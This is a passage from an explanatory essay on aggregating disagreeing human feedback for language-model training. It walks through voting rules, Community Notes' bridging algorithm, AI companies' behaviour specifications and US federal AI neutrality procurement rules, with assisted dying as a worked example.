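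Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, which is a problem for a rule that picks the answer with the highest minimum score across groups. Suppose supporters of autonomy score answer A at 2, a balanced answer at 1 and answer B at 0, while supporters of protection score them at 0, 1 and 2. The minimum scores are 0, 1 and 0, so the balanced answer wins. If we add 10 to every score from the supporters of protection, their choices stay the same, but the minimum scores become 2, 1 and 0, so A wins. A weighted sum of the groups' scores avoids this problem because adding a constant to one group's scores raises every answer's total equally. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under weak assumptions, no other way of combining the scores avoids it.

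One fix is to measure how far each answer falls short of each group's favourite. A falls 2 points short for supporters of protection, B falls 2 points short for supporters of autonomy, and the balanced answer falls 1 point short for each group. Adding a constant to all of a group's scores doesn't change these gaps. Comparing them still assumes that a point means the same to both groups. It also gives a very small group as much influence as a large one. If a developer counted people who object to any discussion of assisted dying as a separate group, the rule might favour an answer that refuses to discuss it.

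### Voting rules

Voting rules can combine people's preferences without comparing how strongly they feel. The developer estimates how often each answer would beat each of the others, then applies a rule chosen in advance. Ordinary training already ranks answers much as a Borda count would. In 2023 Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Nash learning, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time. If A beats every rival by 60% to 40%, a model trained this way will give A every time, unless training also keeps it close to its original behaviour.

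The rule for combining people's preferences can change which option wins. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users score a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third score the short summary at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The rest score the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries tie for the highest average score, at 1.33 each, while the medium one averages 1. But a majority prefers the medium summary to each of the others, so it wins under majority rule and under a Borda count. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion", though someone who wanted a compromise might see it as a success. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions, so a developer has to decide which condition to give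 up.

### Agreement across opposed camps

Community Notes, the system that lets users of X add context to misleading posts, rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. Stefan Wojcik and colleagues described its scoring in 2022, when the site was still Twitter. Raters mark a proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). An algorithm then finds the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings in the formula

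predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) · f(note).

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, i(rater) is the rater's generosity, and the two f terms place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The algorithm infers this scale from the ratings alone, without data on anyone's politics. i(note) is the helpfulness that viewpoints don't explain. The algorithm penalises large i terms more heavily than large f terms, so it attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where it can. In the published version, a note normally needs an i(note) of at least 0.40 before X shows it to everyone.

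Suppose a developer scored answers about assisted dying this way, with 70 raters at +1 on the viewpoint scale, 30 at −1 and a baseline of 0.5. All 70 find answer A helpful and none of the 30 do. Ignoring the penalty and differences in raters' generosity, 0.5 + i + f = 1 and 0.5 + i − f = 0, so A's i is 0. Answer B, with the opposite ratings, also gets 0. A balanced answer that 65% of each camp find helpful gets 0.15 and ranks first, although more people find A helpful. The size of the camps doesn't affect these scores. The balanced answer would need 90% approval from both camps to reach 0.40.

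This rule assumes that the algorithm has found the division that matters, and that agreement across it is a sign of quality. Both camps can share a mistake, and a true statement that one camp dislikes may never pass. Most proposed notes on X don't reach the threshold. A social network can leave a post without a note, but a chatbot that gave only answers with this level of support would often be unable to answer.

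### Is variation valuable in itself?

So far, disagreement has mattered because it helps a developer make a better decision. Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that preserving disagreement, apart from annotation errors such as misclicks, is an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German). Their reason is that language models now influence people's decisions and political beliefs. If millions of people consult the same few models, a dataset that turns divided opinion into one verdict could narrow public debate even if no benchmark score fell. A supporter could add that if Daniel's vote mattered only as a signal, a developer could discard it once it stopped improving accuracy.

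The position paper recommends recruiting annotators as carefully as a survey would and publishing each person's labels, though it acknowledges that this costs more. It also acknowledges that a single decision is sometimes unavoidable, as in a court ruling, but notes that judges can record a dissent alongside the ruling. A chatbot could similarly give one recommendation and report that many people reject it.

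A harder objection is that some views should not be reproduced. Some annotators may sincerely see nothing wrong with a racist joke, and it is hard to see why a model should tell the joke in proportion to their numbers. Fazelpour and Fleisher defend only "relevant" disagreement, arguing that not all disagreement leads to better results. They count disagreement about complex factual questions as relevant, where a dissenter may know something the majority doesn't. On contested value questions, though, people will disagree about what is relevant. A developer can reduce the problem by keeping every sincere label in the dataset, including those from people who liked the joke, and setting a separate rule for what the model may write.

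### Written rules for contested topics

A developer can also write a rule for how the model should behave and ask annotators to apply it. A label is then correct if it follows the rule, whatever the annotator thinks about assisted dying. Ali and colleagues object that fixed principles bypass human disagreement, but it is more precise to say that they move it from labeling to drafting the principles.

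The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 calls for balance on questions where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Claude should generally not volunteer an opinion on these topics. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't welcome it. The constitution uses words such as "good" in their ordinary sense and leaves open whether ethics is objective, dependent on culture, indeterminate or even confused.

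OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from the company, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result. It cites human autonomy and intellectual freedom as reasons. In the 2025 version, the section "Assume an objective point of view" tells the model to describe the significant views fairly and discuss most moral questions without taking a stance, but to state clearly that violations of basic human rights are wrong. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists this section among the user-level rules, so users can ask for something else. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* doubts that "important context" can be separated from controversy.

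Neither assisted-dying answer is a good default under either company's rules, because each argues for one side. An annotator applying those rules would prefer the balanced answer. If the user had asked for the strongest case for autonomy, A would be the correct choice.

The July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* requires language models bought by US federal agencies to be truthful and not to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them. The White House describes DEI in AI as including the suppression or distortion of facts, so it treats a dispute partly about values as one about accuracy. Brookings asks what being free of such dogmas would mean in practice.

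*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the budget director, turned the order into instructions for agencies and restated the neutrality principle without mentioning DEI. New contracts for language models must require compliance with both principles, and vendors must give users a way to report violations. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. A contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) defines neutrality as not systematically favouring or disfavouring "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. Contractors must test for bias, using matched pairs of prompts where feasible, and the department may withhold payment if they don't fix the problems it finds.

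Agencies now differ in how they word the requirement. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of 20 October 2026 describes compliance as mandatory and supplies template wording. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, has dropped its ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". It now asks for "reasonable efforts" to make models answer factual questions accurately, but keeps the right to test them for "unsolicited ideological content".

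Matched prompts are a sensible test for assisted dying: an evaluator can ask for the case for legalisation and the case against it, then compare their quality. The same test would penalise an accurate model on whether vaccines cause autism, because one of the two views is false. The Energy Department's clause requires both accuracy and neutrality without ranking them, so someone has to separate factual topics from evaluative ones before testing.

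### Robustness relative to a stated target

A robust method doesn't need to assume a moral truth if the developer states what the method should recover. The developer has to name the population whose judgments count, the question they answer and the rule for combining their answers. An error is then anything that moves the result away from the answer that population would give to that question under that rule.

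Suppose the developer wants to estimate what share of a country's adults think A reaches the better conclusion about terminally ill people. The developer asks the hundred annotators, and 70 choose A. Repeated questions and a follow-up with people who changed their answers suggest that 2% of labels are slips. At that flip rate, Robust DPO's correction raises the estimate from 70% to 71%, whereas an assumed flip rate of 20% would raise it to 83%.

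The choice of annotators may matter more than their slips. Suppose 60 of the hundred are under 35, and 48 of them chose A, as did 22 of the 40 older annotators. That is 70% overall. If only 30% of the country's adults are under 35, the estimate for the country is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 55%, or 62.5%, ignoring the small correction for slips. Removing Daniel's vote would make the estimate worse, because he is an adult of that country and meant what he chose. Nadia can agree with this and still think he is wrong about assisted dying.

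Other targets give other results for the same pair and make different things errors.

| Stated target | Result for the pair | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the country's adults | 62.5% for A | Discarding Daniel's vote as noise |
| Majority of those adults | A | Letting spammers decide a close vote |
| Each user's own preference | A for Nadia, B for Daniel | Giving Daniel the majority's choice |
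| Smallest loss for the worse-served camp | Neither, if a balanced answer is available | Treating the two camps as one |
| Agreement across camps | Neither | Letting the larger camp decide |
| A written rule of balance | Neither, by default | Choosing A because one agrees with it |

A moral realist can object that people's views may be mistaken even when they are recorded accurately. A well-run survey of slaveholders, for example, would have accurately recorded their mistaken views about slavery. A developer could choose a different population or, as OpenAI did, add a rule that protects basic rights. Either choice would need a moral argument, because collecting more labels from the slaveholders would not have supported it.
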